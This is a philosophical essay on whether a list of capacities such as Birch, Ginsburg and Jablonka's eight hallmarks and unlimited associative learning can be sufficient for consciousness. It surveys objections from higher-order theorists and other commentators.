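# Whether a list of cognitive capacities can be sufficient for consciousness without a mechanism

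## What it means for a list of capacities to be sufficient for experience

A list of capacities is sufficient for consciousness if every system that has all of them is conscious. Some researchers think the field can already agree on such a list, although nobody has explained how a brain produces experience and the leading theories contradict one another. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) made the clearest proposal of this kind in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*. They named eight "hallmarks", including selective attention and an evaluative system, and argued that a living organism with all eight has experiences. Whether they are right depends largely on what "conscious", "capacity" and "sufficient" mean, and the looser everyday uses of these words can mislead.

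### Experience and access

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like, for the system itself, to be in it. Philosophers usually explain the idea through examples that share this feature and contrasting cases that lack it. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, asks readers to pinch the back of a hand and notice the sting, to hum a tune silently, and to recall how thirst or dizziness feels. Other things that go on in a mind have no such feel. People don't experience the early visual processing that extracts an object's shape from the light on the retina. Most people also know that pomegranates are red, but that knowledge is almost always unused and unfelt.

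Schwitzgebel argues that a scientific term needs no stricter definition if shared examples make clear what it refers to. Researchers don't have a stricter definition of consciousness anyway, because they disagree about which measurements would reveal it, which simpler concepts make it up, and what its causes and effects are. The disagreement about causes and effects matters most here. If researchers agreed on a definition of experience by what it does, they could settle whether a list of capacities is sufficient by checking it against that definition.

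*On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block 1995) distinguishes experience from access consciousness. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech, though Block does not require speech, so that chimpanzees can qualify. Experience and access consciousness usually occur together. For example, a thirsty person who sees a glass of water has a visual experience of the glass and can use what they see to reach for it.

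Experience and access both seem to be missing in blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in an area of their visual field, yet when an experimenter makes them choose, they guess correctly whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. The information influences their guesses, but they cannot reason from it or act on it unprompted. Block imagined a "superblindsighter" who would have access without visual experience. This patient learns to prompt himself, so that the presence of a line simply comes to mind, as some people just know which direction is north. No such patient appears to exist. Block's example of experience without access is someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's description, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only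 at noon.

Block used the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness to challenge a popular argument about what consciousness does. Several writers had argued that because blindsight patients lack consciousness of the stimulus and cannot use information about it, the function of consciousness must be to make information usable. But the patients also lack access, which could explain the failure by itself. The same mistake is easy to make with a list of capacities. Attention, memory and integration are things a system does with information, so they seem to belong with access, and it would take a further argument to show that experience comes with them.

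### Capacity, architecture and mechanism

A capacity, such as keeping time, is something a system can do, described without saying how. *A Walk Through Time*, a history of clocks from the US standards agency NIST, divides every clock into a regular process that marks off equal intervals and a means of counting them and displaying the result. That division is an architecture: it identifies the functional units and how they connect, but leaves open what they are made of. A mechanism consists of the actual parts at work. In one ancient kind of water clock, water runs into a marked vessel at a constant rate and its level shows the hour. In a pendulum clock, a swinging weight regulates a train of gears. In a quartz clock, a circuit counts a crystal's vibrations.

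Philosophers of science use the word in much the same sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for that phenomenon. The organisation is essential, since a heap of clock parts keeps no time. An architecture, on this picture, is a mechanism with details missing, and **

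 *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011) treats functional analyses of the mind in this way, as sketches of mechanisms.

The same capacity can come from different mechanisms, as timekeeping does in clocks. Multiple realizability is the corresponding thesis about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* uses pain as an example, since physical states with nothing in common at the physical level might all realise the same pain. If this is true of experience in general, a list of capacities may lose little by ignoring mechanisms.

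A demanding description of a capacity can exclude some mechanisms without mentioning any. NIST notes that the flow of water is very hard to control, so water clocks could never be highly accurate. Water is therefore good enough for a device that roughly marks the hours, but not for one that must stay within a second a day. But a water clock can also put out a fire, and no description of timekeeping, however demanding, would reveal that. A defender of lists must hope that experience is more like accuracy than like wetness. Block raises the possibility that experience might instead be like the water in a hydraulic computer, which plays a causal role there even though an electrical computer with the same organisation uses no water.

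### Necessary, sufficient and jointly sufficient

A condition is necessary for something if the thing cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the thing. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, points out that air is necessary for human life but not sufficient, since people with plenty of air can still die of thirst. An uneventful flight from Calgary to Vancouver is sufficient for getting there but not necessary, because one could also go by train or bicycle. Conditions are jointly sufficient when anything that meets all of them has the property, even if no single condition is enough.

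Birch and colleagues claim that their hallmarks are jointly sufficient for experience, not that any one of them is necessary, so an animal that lacks several may still be conscious. Even a panpsychist, who holds that experience is a basic feature of all matter, can accept the list while thinking that experience requires far less.

Adding items to a sufficient list cannot spoil it. Suppose that attention and memory were jointly sufficient. Anything with attention, memory and agency has attention and memory, so it would be conscious too. More generally, let L be a list and L+ the same list with further items:

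- Every system that satisfies L+ also satisfies L.
- So if every system that satisfies L is conscious, every system that satisfies L+ is conscious.

It follows that we should be at least as confident that L+ is sufficient as that L is. Making an item stricter has the same effect as adding one, because both reduce the set of systems that pass. This is why Birch and colleagues say that a longer and more demanding list is more plausibly sufficient.

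A safer claim can still be false, however. Swartz gives the example of a philosophy textbook that listed five conditions as jointly sufficient for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player: a working machine, good batteries, earphones plugged in, an undamaged tape with music on it, and correct use of the controls. Swartz's students replied that the listener might be deaf, the earphones broken, or the tape at its end, and Swartz saw no practical limit to the conditions that could be added. Each added condition made the claim safer without making it true. If experience depends on something other than capacities, a list of capacities could grow in the same way and never become sufficient.

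A list that included sophisticated language and symbolic art would be very hard to dispute, since hardly anyone doubts that modern humans are conscious, but it would be nearly useless for the same reason. Birch and colleagues reject such traits as markers of the origin of consciousness because they would show only that consciousness is at least as old as behaviourally modern humans. A useful list has to be demanding enough to persuade people, but animals whose consciousness is disputed must still be able to meet it.

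### Which possibilities count against the claim

A condition is metaphysically sufficient for a result if it guarantees that result in every possible world, including worlds with other laws of nature. It is nomologically sufficient if it guarantees the result under the actual laws of nature. Releasing a stone in a vacuum above the Moon's surface is nomologically sufficient for its falling, but not metaphysically sufficient, because a world without gravity is possible.

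The difference between metaphysical and nomological sufficiency determines whether zombies are relevant. In philosophy, a zombie is a creature with the same information processing as a person but no experience. Block thinks zombies are conceptually possible, though he concedes that this is very controversial. If a zombie exists in any possible world, then human capacities are not metaphysically sufficient for experience, since the zombie has those capacities without the experience. But that world may have different laws connecting brains with experience, so being able to imagine a zombie is no evidence that the actual laws permit one. Birch and colleagues claim only nomological sufficiency, so they set zombies aside as irrelevant.

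That answer works well against a zombie that is a physical copy of a person. It works less well against Block's own example, a robot that is computationally identical to a person but whose silicon brain does not support experience. Such a robot might require no change in the laws, because silicon may not produce experience in this world. The claim avoids this counterexample because Birch and colleagues apply their list only to living organisms. This restriction makes no difference to the study of animals, all of which are alive. But it means the claim is not wholly free of mechanism, since "living" already constrains what a system is made of and how it works. It also means the list alone cannot settle whether a machine is conscious.

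### Four theories of consciousness

Researchers also judge a list by the theory they favour. In 2022 the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness held a public debate between proponents of rival theories. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, sets out the proponents' positions.

Global workspace theory, as the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene presents it, holds that a piece of information becomes conscious when a widely distributed network of neurons amplifies it and broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Those systems can then name it, remember it or act on it. Dehaene regards consciousness as a kind of information processing that a machine could in principle carry out.

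According to Victor Lamme's **recurrent processing theory**, the first sweep of signals forward through the visual areas is unconscious, and experience arises when higher areas send signals back to lower ones. On this view, the later spread of activity to frontal regions serves attention, memory and report.

According to higher-order theory, a system that represents something experiences it only if the system is also in some way aware of being in that state, which takes a further representation of the state itself. Stephen Fleming explained that a representation of a red apple can guide a hand towards the apple without any experience of it.

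Integrated information theory starts from properties that its proponents find in every experience, such as being specific and unified. They then ask what a physical system must be like to account for those properties. According to the theory, an experience is a structure of causes and effects within the system, not a computation, a function or a process.

Proponents of these theories can object to a list of capacities for different reasons. Workspace theorists have the least to object to, since broadcast is one of the eight hallmarks. Higher-order theorists can object that the list omits awareness of one's own states, which a longer list could in principle include. Integrated information theorists can object to any such list, because on their view no capacity is what makes a system conscious. They accept that consciousness and adaptation to a complex environment may evolve together, but hold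 that they need not.

A list of capacities is nomologically sufficient for experience if, under the actual laws of nature, every mechanism that could give a living organism all the capacities on the list would also give it experience. Even people who think experience depends on the right causal structure could accept that some list is sufficient in this sense, provided that every organism with the listed capacities also had that structure. The human case alone cannot settle whether a list is sufficient. Humans are the only species whose members can confirm their experiences by verbal report, but they have both the capacities and a particular kind of brain, and their experience might depend on either. The question is whether anyone can know from the capacities alone that every mechanism that could provide them produces experience, before knowing what those mechanisms are or how any of them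 produces it.

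## The case for a sufficient list: eight hallmarks of consciousness

Researchers who want to know whether another mammal has experiences can look at its brain. Other mammals have a cortex, as humans do, and probably inherited from our common ancestors the circuits that seem to support experience. This approach fails outside the mammals, because animals such as trout, bees and octopuses have no cortex. In *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, Birch (2019) pointed out that any experience these animals have probably comes from different mechanisms, so the missing cortex does not show that they lack experience. A list of capacities avoids this problem, since a bee can pass or fail a memory test whatever its brain looks like.

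Birch reviewed *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, a 2019 book in which Ginsburg and Jablonka argued that one kind of learning reveals consciousness. A year later the three published the paper with the eight hallmarks.

### A model from research on the origin of life

The method comes from biology. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, yet they still study its origin. Birch and colleagues think this is because biologists agree on a list of capacities that are jointly sufficient for life, which the chemist Tibor Gánti called hallmarks. A system that has them keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings, metabolises, stays stable, stores information, regulates its internal conditions, grows, reproduces and eventually dies. Other biologists' lists differ somewhat but largely overlap. A biologist who thinks life is essentially metabolism and one who thinks it is essentially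 reproduction can both accept that something with all of Gánti's hallmarks is alive.

It is hard to look for so many hallmarks in the remote past. Gánti, and later John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, therefore proposed a single property that could not exist unless systems with all the hallmarks existed too. They chose unlimited heredity, the capacity to form lineages that can continue indefinitely and vary in open-ended ways. DNA provides this capacity. A stretch of DNA only 100 bases long has 4^100 possible sequences, or about 10^60, while the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so real lineages will never try them all. With limited heredity, there are few possible variants, and evolution soon runs out of new ones.

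Birch and colleagues call a property of this kind a transition marker, meaning that evidence of it is evidence that a major evolutionary transition is complete. A marker gives people with different theories the same questions to work on, such as when it first appeared and what the simplest system with it would be like. Gánti's answer to the second question was an abstract chemical model called the chemoton. Irvine (2021) explains in *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker* that some versions of the chemoton are capable only of limited heredity and others of unlimited heredity, so together they suggest a path from chemistry to full life.

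Viruses look like a counterexample to using unlimited heredity as a marker of life, because they have it and on many views are not alive. Birch and colleagues answer that a virus can copy itself only with the help of a living host, so its heredity is derived from the host's original heredity, and a world containing only viruses is impossible. This answer keeps the marker but weakens it, because unlimited heredity now shows only that there is life somewhere, not that the thing with the heredity is itself alive. The corresponding weakness probably matters little for consciousness, since no known animal relies on another organism for its ability to learn in the way that a virus relies on its host to copy itself.

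Browning and Veit (2021), in *Evolutionary biology meets consciousness*, another review of the 2019 book, have qualms about drawing concrete conclusions from an abstract similarity between life and consciousness. Their caution seems right. Hardly anyone suspects that a system could have all of Gánti's hallmarks and not be alive, but many people suspect that a system could have every capacity on a list and still not have experiences. The history of biology is a good reason to expect a list to be useful for organising research, but not much of a reason to think that any particular list is sufficient for experience.

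### The eight hallmarks

The list draws on features that many philosophers and neurobiologists had already connected with consciousness. Birch and colleagues describe each feature by the brain processes involved, the behaviour that would reveal it, and how it appears in experience. The descriptions of experience apply only to conscious animals, so they can't be part of a test for consciousness.

Global accessibility and broadcast means that information from perception, memory and evaluation comes together and then goes back out to those systems and others. An animal shows this when it learns patterns that combine senses, such as a colour paired with a smell. This is a minimal form of the workspace in global workspace theory. In *The learning‑consciousness connection*, their reply to nine commentaries, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) add that the workspace need not supply verbal report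 or rational planning, which they regard as optional extras that infants and most animals lack.

Binding and differentiation is the capacity to perceive whole objects and distinguish them from one another. An animal that registered only colours and shapes, without combining them into objects, could not tell a scene with a blue box and a red ball from one with a red box and a blue ball, because both contain the same features.

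Selective attention and exclusion make some stimuli more salient and others less so. One behavioural sign is that distraction impairs learning.

An organism has intentionality, or aboutness, if some of its internal states represent the world or its own body. The authors associate intentionality with the brain's layered maps of the body and its surroundings, and with behaviour guided by a representation of a goal.

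Integration over time means combining information from different moments. If a pigeon sees a green disc, waits while the screen is blank, and then pecks the green disc among several, it has remembered something about the first disc. People experience this integration when they hear a melody rather than unrelated notes.

An evaluative system marks stimuli and actions as good or bad for the organism, weighs competing needs, and revises these evaluations. If the food in a maze moves from the left arm to the right, an animal with a flexible evaluative system soon starts going right.

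The hallmark of agency and embodiment requires a body and some control over what it does. The behavioural sign is exploration in which each movement changes what the animal senses, and what it senses guides the next movement.

The last hallmark is registering a distinction between self and other. When a person's eyes move, the image of the room sweeps across the retina, but the room appears still because the brain has allowed for the movement it caused. The 2020 paper uses a clinical example as the behavioural sign of this hallmark. People with damage to their model of the body, for instance after a stroke, may feel that a limb is not theirs. This sign is of little help with fish, which cannot report whether a body part feels like their own.

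An organism that satisfied the whole list would perceive objects, remember them for a while, care about them, act on them and keep track of its own part in what happened. The case for sufficiency is that the list leaves out very little of what people ordinarily associate with basic experience, and what it does leave out, such as language and inner speech, seems unnecessary for experience.

### Unlimited associative learning

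Checking an animal for eight hallmarks would be slow, so Ginsburg and Jablonka looked for a single marker of consciousness, comparable to unlimited heredity as a marker of life. They chose unlimited associative learning (UAL).

Associative learning links one stimulus with another, or an action with its result. A dog that hears a bell before every meal comes to salivate at the bell. Much simpler animals can learn in this way too, so associative learning as such is a poor sign of experience. UAL is a more powerful version with five further features:

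- It works on compound stimuli. An animal can learn about a pattern as a whole, such as a black-and-yellow object that buzzes and has a particular smell. In a strict test, a light alone and an odour alone bring nothing and the two together bring food, so the animal must learn about the combination.
- It works on novel stimuli, which trigger no reflex and have no earlier association with reward or punishment. A pattern of yellow spots on a blue flower might mean nothing to a bee until the bee finds nectar there.
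- It allows second-order conditioning. A rat learns that a light predicts food, then that a tone predicts the light, and begins to respond to the tone although the tone has never come with food. Chains of such links can grow long.
- It allows trace conditioning, in which a gap separates the stimulus from what it predicts. A tone sounds and stops, and a puff of air hits a rabbit's eye a moment later. To learn the connection the rabbit has to relate the puff to something no longer present.
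- The values it attaches to things are easy to rewrite. A rat that presses a lever for a certain food and then becomes ill from that food will quickly lose interest in the lever.

The learning is "unlimited" in the same sense as heredity. An animal that could discriminate 50 features and learn about any combination of them would face 2^50 possible compounds, or about 10^15. At one per second, it would need some 36 million years to get through them. Real animals have blind spots and biases, but even so, none could come close to forming all the associations open to it.

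In 2019, Birch described UAL as having three features: compound stimuli, novel stimuli and second-order conditioning. The 2020 paper added trace conditioning and rewritable values. These additions make UAL a safer sign of consciousness, since fewer animals can now pass without having the relevant capacities, but showing that a species passes requires better evidence.

Birch and colleagues say that the five features form a natural cluster. None of them logically implies the others, but they would depend on one another in the wild. An animal often glimpses only part of a pattern and has to fill in the rest. Once it has learned that the whole pattern is dangerous, learning that the fragment is a warning amounts to second-order conditioning. Comparing two patterns requires a memory that can bridge the gap between them. And these abilities would be of little use if the animal valued a feeding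 site as highly as before after a predator moved in nearby. If Birch and colleagues are right, the features should tend to appear together as a young animal develops and across species, and an injury that impairs one should impair the others to some extent. Damage to the hippocampus disrupts trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats, so they predict that it will also disrupt second-order conditioning and the learning of novel compounds.

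The authors conjecture that most vertebrates have UAL, along with some arthropods, including honey bees and fruit flies, and the coleoid cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). They tentatively exclude sea slugs and other gastropods, segmented worms and nematodes, though a pond snail has shown second-order conditioning with tastes and many species remain unstudied. They find no evidence of UAL in plants. The one experiment that reported even limited associative learning in peas failed to replicate.

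The evidence for this distribution is patchy. Experimenters had found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about novel compounds in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but always in separate studies. As of 2020 there was no known direct test of the whole package in these animals. Honey bees can learn about novel compound images and can do second-order conditioning with odours, but Birch noted that nobody had looked for second-order conditioning on novel compounds, which even the three-feature version of UAL requires. Bees might use two different mechanisms for images and odours, neither of which amounts to UAL. Trace conditioning with odours is also hard to test, because some of the smell may linger after the experimenter has switched it off.

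Birch also thought that the 2019 book exaggerated the evidence. Ginsburg and Jablonka had counted navigation, number learning and concept learning as proxies for UAL, although the relation between these abilities and UAL is unclear. The book attributed UAL to all vertebrates and many arthropods, but the paper Birch later wrote with Ginsburg and Jablonka attributes it to most vertebrates and some arthropods.

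If the conjecture is right, UAL probably arose three times. In the lecture slides *Consciousness as we know it*, Jablonka, Ginsburg and Bronfman date its origin in arthropods and vertebrates to the Cambrian period, roughly 540 to 485 million years ago, and in cephalopods to about 250 million years later. Because UAL is a transition marker, these are only the latest dates for the origin of experience, which could be older than UAL in any of these lineages.

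### From learning to experience

The argument that connects UAL with consciousness is short:

- Under the actual laws of nature, a living organism with all eight hallmarks is conscious.
- An organism in which UAL has evolved has all eight hallmarks.
- So an organism in which UAL has evolved is conscious.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Birch and colleagues support the claim that UAL requires the hallmarks by asking, for each one, how an organism could manage UAL without it.

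| Hallmark | Why UAL is supposed to need it |
|---|---|
| Global accessibility and broadcast | Associations can combine information from several senses |
| Binding and differentiation | Features must join to make a compound stimulus |
| Selective attention and exclusion | The compound must stand out from its background |
| Intentionality | A stored association must represent the stimulus it concerns |
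| Integration over time | Chains of association extend over many moments |
| Evaluative system | Reinforcement has no effect unless outcomes have value |
| Agency and embodiment | Learning about actions takes an organism that selects and performs them |
| Self/other distinction | The animal must not confuse the effects of its own movements with outside events |

These are arguments about what it would plausibly take to build such a learner, and the authors present them that way. The argument for binding is among the stronger ones, since it is hard to see how anything could learn about a compound without binding its features in some way. Evaluation and agency are also hard to dispute, because even simple conditioning needs a basic form of evaluation, and learning about actions needs a basic form of agency, however simple the learning is. Neither therefore does much to distinguish UAL from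 the limited learning that the authors regard as insufficient.

On this account, UAL needs "some basic form" of most of the hallmarks, and the argument works only if the same basic forms are enough for experience. These premises are in tension. The richer and more humanlike the required attention, the easier it is to believe that the hallmarks suffice for consciousness, but the harder it is to believe that a fruit fly must have them all in order to learn.

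Artificial systems raise a different problem, since engineers might build a machine that has UAL but few of the hallmarks. Birch and colleagues answer, as they do for viruses, that the machine's learning would derive from that of the conscious organisms that designed it. The argument therefore concerns UAL that has evolved.

The two premises can also fail separately. If some organism were capable of UAL without one of the hallmarks, researchers would lose a convenient test, but the list might still be sufficient for experience. Most of the early objections to UAL are of this kind.

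### Why only sufficiency

Showing that the hallmarks are also necessary would have made it possible to say which animals are not conscious. Mallatt, who wrote one of the nine commentaries, wanted Birch and colleagues to do this, and proposed that an animal without integrated internal maps of its body and the outside world is not a serious candidate for consciousness. Birch and colleagues saw the appeal of this but declined. They expect wider agreement if they stay neutral on as much as possible, and they do not want to infer the absence of experience from the absence of any one component, however central.

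They also expect borderline cases. A chemoton that lacks a replicating molecule is neither clearly alive nor clearly lifeless, and they suspect that consciousness also emerged gradually. A sufficient condition can still identify clear cases, even if it doesn't settle the borderline ones.

Newborn babies are another reason not to treat UAL as necessary for consciousness. They may not yet be capable of UAL, but it would be rash to conclude that they feel nothing. Jablonka and colleagues compare such cases to human red blood cells, which live for about 120 days even though they have no nucleus and therefore no heredity system of their own. Similarly, an individual could be conscious without UAL if it had the underlying organisation that evolved to support UAL.

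This modesty was not always so clear. Browning and Veit read the 2019 book as offering a set of necessary and sufficient attributes, seven in number:

- global activity and accessibility
- binding and unification
- selection, plasticity, learning and attention
- intentionality
- temporal "thickness", or persistence through time
- values, emotions and goals
- embodiment, agency and a notion of self

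They had grounds for this reading. The lecture slides contain a similar list of seven. They describe the first step of the method as listing "necessary and sufficient" characteristics, then head the list "jointly sufficient". They also say that UAL was necessary and sufficient for minimal consciousness when it first evolved, but only sufficient in the development of individual animals. Browning and Veit found the book similarly unclear on this point. It treats UAL as only sufficient when using it to detect consciousness, but its evolutionary story seems to make the organisation behind UAL necessary as well.

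Most of the seven attributes reappear among the eight hallmarks. The 2020 list has one more item because it separates the self/other distinction from agency and embodiment. The more important difference is in wording. Browning and Veit explain "values, emotions and goals" as the felt valence of experience and "temporal thickness" as the persistence of experiences. A list that includes felt valence is sufficient for experience by definition, so we can't learn from it which capacities bring experience with them. The 2020 list requires an evaluative system and integration over time, which a researcher can describe without assuming that anything is felt, so the claim that it is sufficient is substantive and could be wrong.

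### Two earlier lists

Lists of this kind existed before 2020. Scientists usually establish consciousness in people by accurate report, which is hard to extend to other species, so in *Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals* (2005), Seth, Baars and Edelman turned to brain activity. Human consciousness involves widespread, fairly fast, low-amplitude interactions between the thalamus and the cortex, driven by current tasks and conditions, and other mammals show the same pattern. Seth and his colleagues then suggested more than a dozen further properties of human consciousness that researchers could use to compare species.

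Criteria like these suit a rat well, but they depend partly on a mechanism. Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis objected in *Criteria for Consciousness in Artificial Intelligent Agents* that it makes no sense to look for strong links between thalamus and cortex in an artificial agent. The same problem arises with an octopus, which has no cortex. The hallmarks apply more widely because Birch and colleagues can look for them in behaviour, but behaviour doesn't provide the reassurance of finding the same circuits in another mammal as in ourselves.

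In 2003, the engineer Igor Aleksander and Barry Dunmall took a different route by asking what it feels like to be conscious and writing down the answers as five "axioms". Aleksander (2004), in *Models Consciousness*, presents them in the first person: I am in the middle of a world "out there"; I can recall such worlds and imagine others; I am conscious only of what I attend to; I imagine doing things in the future; and my emotions affect my decisions and my decisions affect my emotions. The researchers then asked what mechanism could support each axiom, and built some of the mechanisms. One mobile robot satisfied the axioms of perception, imagination and attention and, by Aleksander's reckoning, half of planning.

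Aleksander's claim about the list was nearly the reverse of what Birch and colleagues claim about theirs. To Aleksander, the five axioms seemed to be a necessary set, while a sufficient set might be "very large and investigator dependent". Aleksander's own list supports the worry that the choice of items depends on the investigator, because the fifth item in a later plain-language version for Robohub, a robotics website, is the capacity to decide what to do, with no mention of emotion.

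A list meant only to be sufficient can depend somewhat on who writes it. If two researchers disagree about whether to add an item, both can accept the longer list. The risk is that the whole team overlooks an item the list needs.

### Disputes over what belongs on the list

Irvine doubted that UAL is a new kind of marker. Ginsburg and Jablonka had criticised other approaches for merely redescribing some of the conditions for consciousness, and Irvine argued that theirs does the same, at least in part, by restating the list as a set of learning tasks. Learning about compound stimuli is a straightforward test of binding, learning about stimuli that span several senses is a plausible test of broadcast, trace conditioning tests integration over time, and reward learning tests for an evaluative system.

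The charge is fair but less damaging than it seems. If compound learning is simply what binding looks like in an experiment, the claim that UAL requires binding becomes more secure. The charge does weaken the idea that UAL is an independent property that explains why the hallmarks belong together.

Irvine's other, deeper objection is that intentionality, agency, embodiment and the self/other distinction do not correspond this neatly to features of UAL. Together they make up an organism's capacity to represent itself from its own point of view as it moves through space and chooses actions to reach its goals. Irvine thinks UAL is a poor guide to this capacity. A test of trace conditioning shows that an animal can connect events across a gap in time, but reveals little about how it controls a complicated body while its surroundings change. The list therefore splits into two groups, and the group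 concerned with action needs its own marker.

Birch and colleagues reply that the general idea of a point of view is close to the capacity to treat self-caused and other-caused stimuli differently, which UAL already requires. They also sketch a minimal architecture meant to show how the capacities on the list work together. The reply covers only part of what Irvine described, because an animal could register that it had caused a sensation without being good at choosing actions to reach a goal.

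But a list that splits into packages can still be sufficient. Irvine notes that Merker, and Barron and Klein, have argued that the package concerned with action is sufficient for consciousness by itself. If they are right, the full list is also sufficient, since it contains that package. Irvine expects the agreed set of sufficient conditions to unify the research even if no single marker does, and sees no great loss in having several research programmes, each with its own tests.

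In *Learning and the biology of consciousness* (2021), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also accepts that the hallmarks matter in the evolution of consciousness, but suggests that the marker, unlimited associative learning (UAL), may have a more limited role. An active animal has to respond to events as they happen, whether or not it learns from them. Its own quick movements cause many sensations, which it must immediately sort from those that come from outside. Attention, binding and integration help with this, so their roles extend beyond UAL.

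Birch and colleagues see no conflict between Godfrey-Smith's point and their own view. A lineage that has evolved the capacities behind UAL can use them for other things, and a young animal may use binding and attention before it has the long-term memory that UAL also needs. They concede that real-time action may have contributed more than learning to the Cambrian explosion, a rapid diversification of animals. But if the hallmarks are useful for action, as Godfrey-Smith suggests, some animals may have all of them and still be poor learners. Tests of learning would miss those animals, even though they would count as conscious according to the list.

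Rudrauf and Williford raised an objection that could threaten the list itself. According to Birch and colleagues, the pair proposed adding "3D projective geometrical processing", by which an organism represents a three-dimensional space as it appears from a particular point of view. UAL does not require this capacity. Birch and colleagues answer that the proposal relies too heavily on vision. They suggest that an animal with no representation of itself in extended space might still experience smells and touches. Researchers can also look for UAL in animals without sophisticated distance vision, which Birch and colleagues count as an advantage.

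The eight hallmarks are not sufficient if experience requires this geometrical processing and an organism could have all eight without it. Adding the processing as a ninth item would make the list more likely to be sufficient, but UAL would no longer guarantee everything on the list, so an animal's success at learning would no longer show that it was conscious. The authors' reply rests on the intuition that a creature with only smell and touch could have experiences. Many people will share that intuition, but it would not persuade someone who thinks all experience has a spatial point of view. Because the authors claim only sufficiency, they don't have to defend each item as necessary, but they still have to show that the list leaves out nothing necessary.

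## The higher-order objection: the list omits awareness of one's own states

Higher-order theorists think the list omits an organism's awareness of its own mental states, which they consider necessary for consciousness. The philosophers Richard Brown and David Rosenthal and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux made this objection in *The Extra Ingredient* (2021), one of the nine commentaries on the 2020 paper. Their title comes from Birch and colleagues, who had described higher-order awareness as an "extra ingredient" without discussing it in detail.

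### Conscious and subliminal perception

The objection starts from subliminal perception. If an experimenter flashes a word very briefly and follows it at once with a pattern, a person can sincerely deny seeing the word even though it affects what they do next. The person has perceived the word without being aware of perceiving it. Brown and colleagues infer that a perception is conscious only if the person is suitably aware of having it. They add that researchers already rely on this difference when they use people's reports to sort conscious perceptions from unconscious ones, because nobody could report a perception without being aware of it.

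Philosophers call this requirement the transitivity principle. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, explain that the awareness has to seem direct. Someone who learns from a trusted friend that they are jealous becomes aware of being jealous, but the jealousy may still not be conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal argue that the principle isn't circular, because being aware of something means representing it, and people can represent things unconsciously. The higher-order state that makes a perception conscious is therefore usually unconscious itself.

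One could object that the principle is about some other kind of consciousness, not experience. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that experience means there is something it is like *for* the organism, and that a state the organism was in no way aware of could not be like anything for it. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar reads the phrase differently, so that a state is an experience if being in it is, by its nature, a way of feeling, whether or not the subject is also aware of the state. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that unconscious anxiety can change someone's mood without there being anything it is like to have the anxiety. Stoljar could reply that the anxiety only causes the mood, which is what the person feels.

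The success of sorting mental states by report is no evidence against experiences that people have without being aware of them. People can only report states they are aware of, so researchers would classify any such experience as unconscious. In Block's example, a person hears a pneumatic drill all morning but notices it only at noon, and the earlier hearing may be an experience of this kind. Sorting by report would give the same results whether or not such experiences exist.

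Even if experience requires awareness of one's own states, the list fails only if a living organism could have all eight hallmarks and still lack that awareness. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, notes that some first-order theorists, who explain consciousness without appealing to awareness of the state, accept that people are in some way aware of their conscious states. A workspace theorist could say that broadcast also produces this awareness. The awareness missing from the list would then be an effect of consciousness rather than part of what makes a state conscious.

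### From each hallmark to all eight

Brown and colleagues therefore need a reason to think the hallmarks can occur without awareness. They go through the list and argue that each item either occurs unconsciously or has no necessary connection with experience:

- Subliminal perceptions can strongly influence later processing, while peripheral vision is often conscious but not globally accessible.
- The visual system binds motion and contrast before a person consciously recognises what is moving.
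- People can direct attention to objects they do not consciously see, according to experiments discussed later.
- Unconscious states can represent the world, and agency can be unconscious too.
- The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, integrates motor signals over time without any experience.
- Receptors that respond to tissue damage already carry a basic kind of evaluation.
- An immune response distinguishes self from other.

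The self-other hallmark is about distinguishing the effects of one's own movements from outside events, which immune cells don't do. The examples of attention and binding are much closer to what Birch and colleagues had in mind.

But even perfect examples would show only that no single hallmark is sufficient, which Birch and colleagues never denied. The fact that each hallmark can occur without experience does not imply that all of them can occur together without it. The inference fails when the items interact. Fuel, oxygen and heat can each be present without a fire, but together they can start one. It also fails when small contributions add up. Each of eight passengers may be light enough for a lift that cannot carry all eight. The inference is safe if the items are irrelevant to the result, both separately and in combination. For example, being heavy, red and square will not make a wooden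 box magnetic.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not impossible" that the hallmarks can occur unconsciously one at a time but not all together. They think this is unlikely because the items "have almost nothing to do with one another" and seem to come from various currently popular theories. If so, the hallmarks would be more like the properties of the box than the ingredients of a fire.

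Rival theorists may have noticed different parts of one system, so the separate origins of the hallmarks don't show that they are unrelated. An animal that learns to avoid a stinging insect uses binding, attention, memory and evaluation on the same information, and the architecture that Birch and colleagues sketched in their reply is meant to connect all the hallmarks in this way. This interaction shows that the hallmarks are related, but it doesn't show that together they produce experience, because the parts of a car engine also work together and nobody concludes that the engine has experiences.

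Most of the examples also concern particular states and processes in people, whereas the claim they are meant to refute is about which organisms can have experiences. Those people have all eight hallmarks and are conscious, so their unconscious states do not show that an organism can satisfy the list without being conscious.

A more relevant finding would be a single episode of learning in which a person showed all the hallmarks with stimuli they never consciously perceived. In their reply, Birch and colleagues say they have seen no evidence that anyone can perform the whole UAL package unconsciously, and cite studies suggesting that even some simpler kinds of learning require conscious perception. Rosenthal, in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness* (2025), urges caution about such comparisons because unconscious perceptions usually involve weaker signals than conscious ones. A person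 may therefore fail to learn because the signal is weak and not because it is unconscious.

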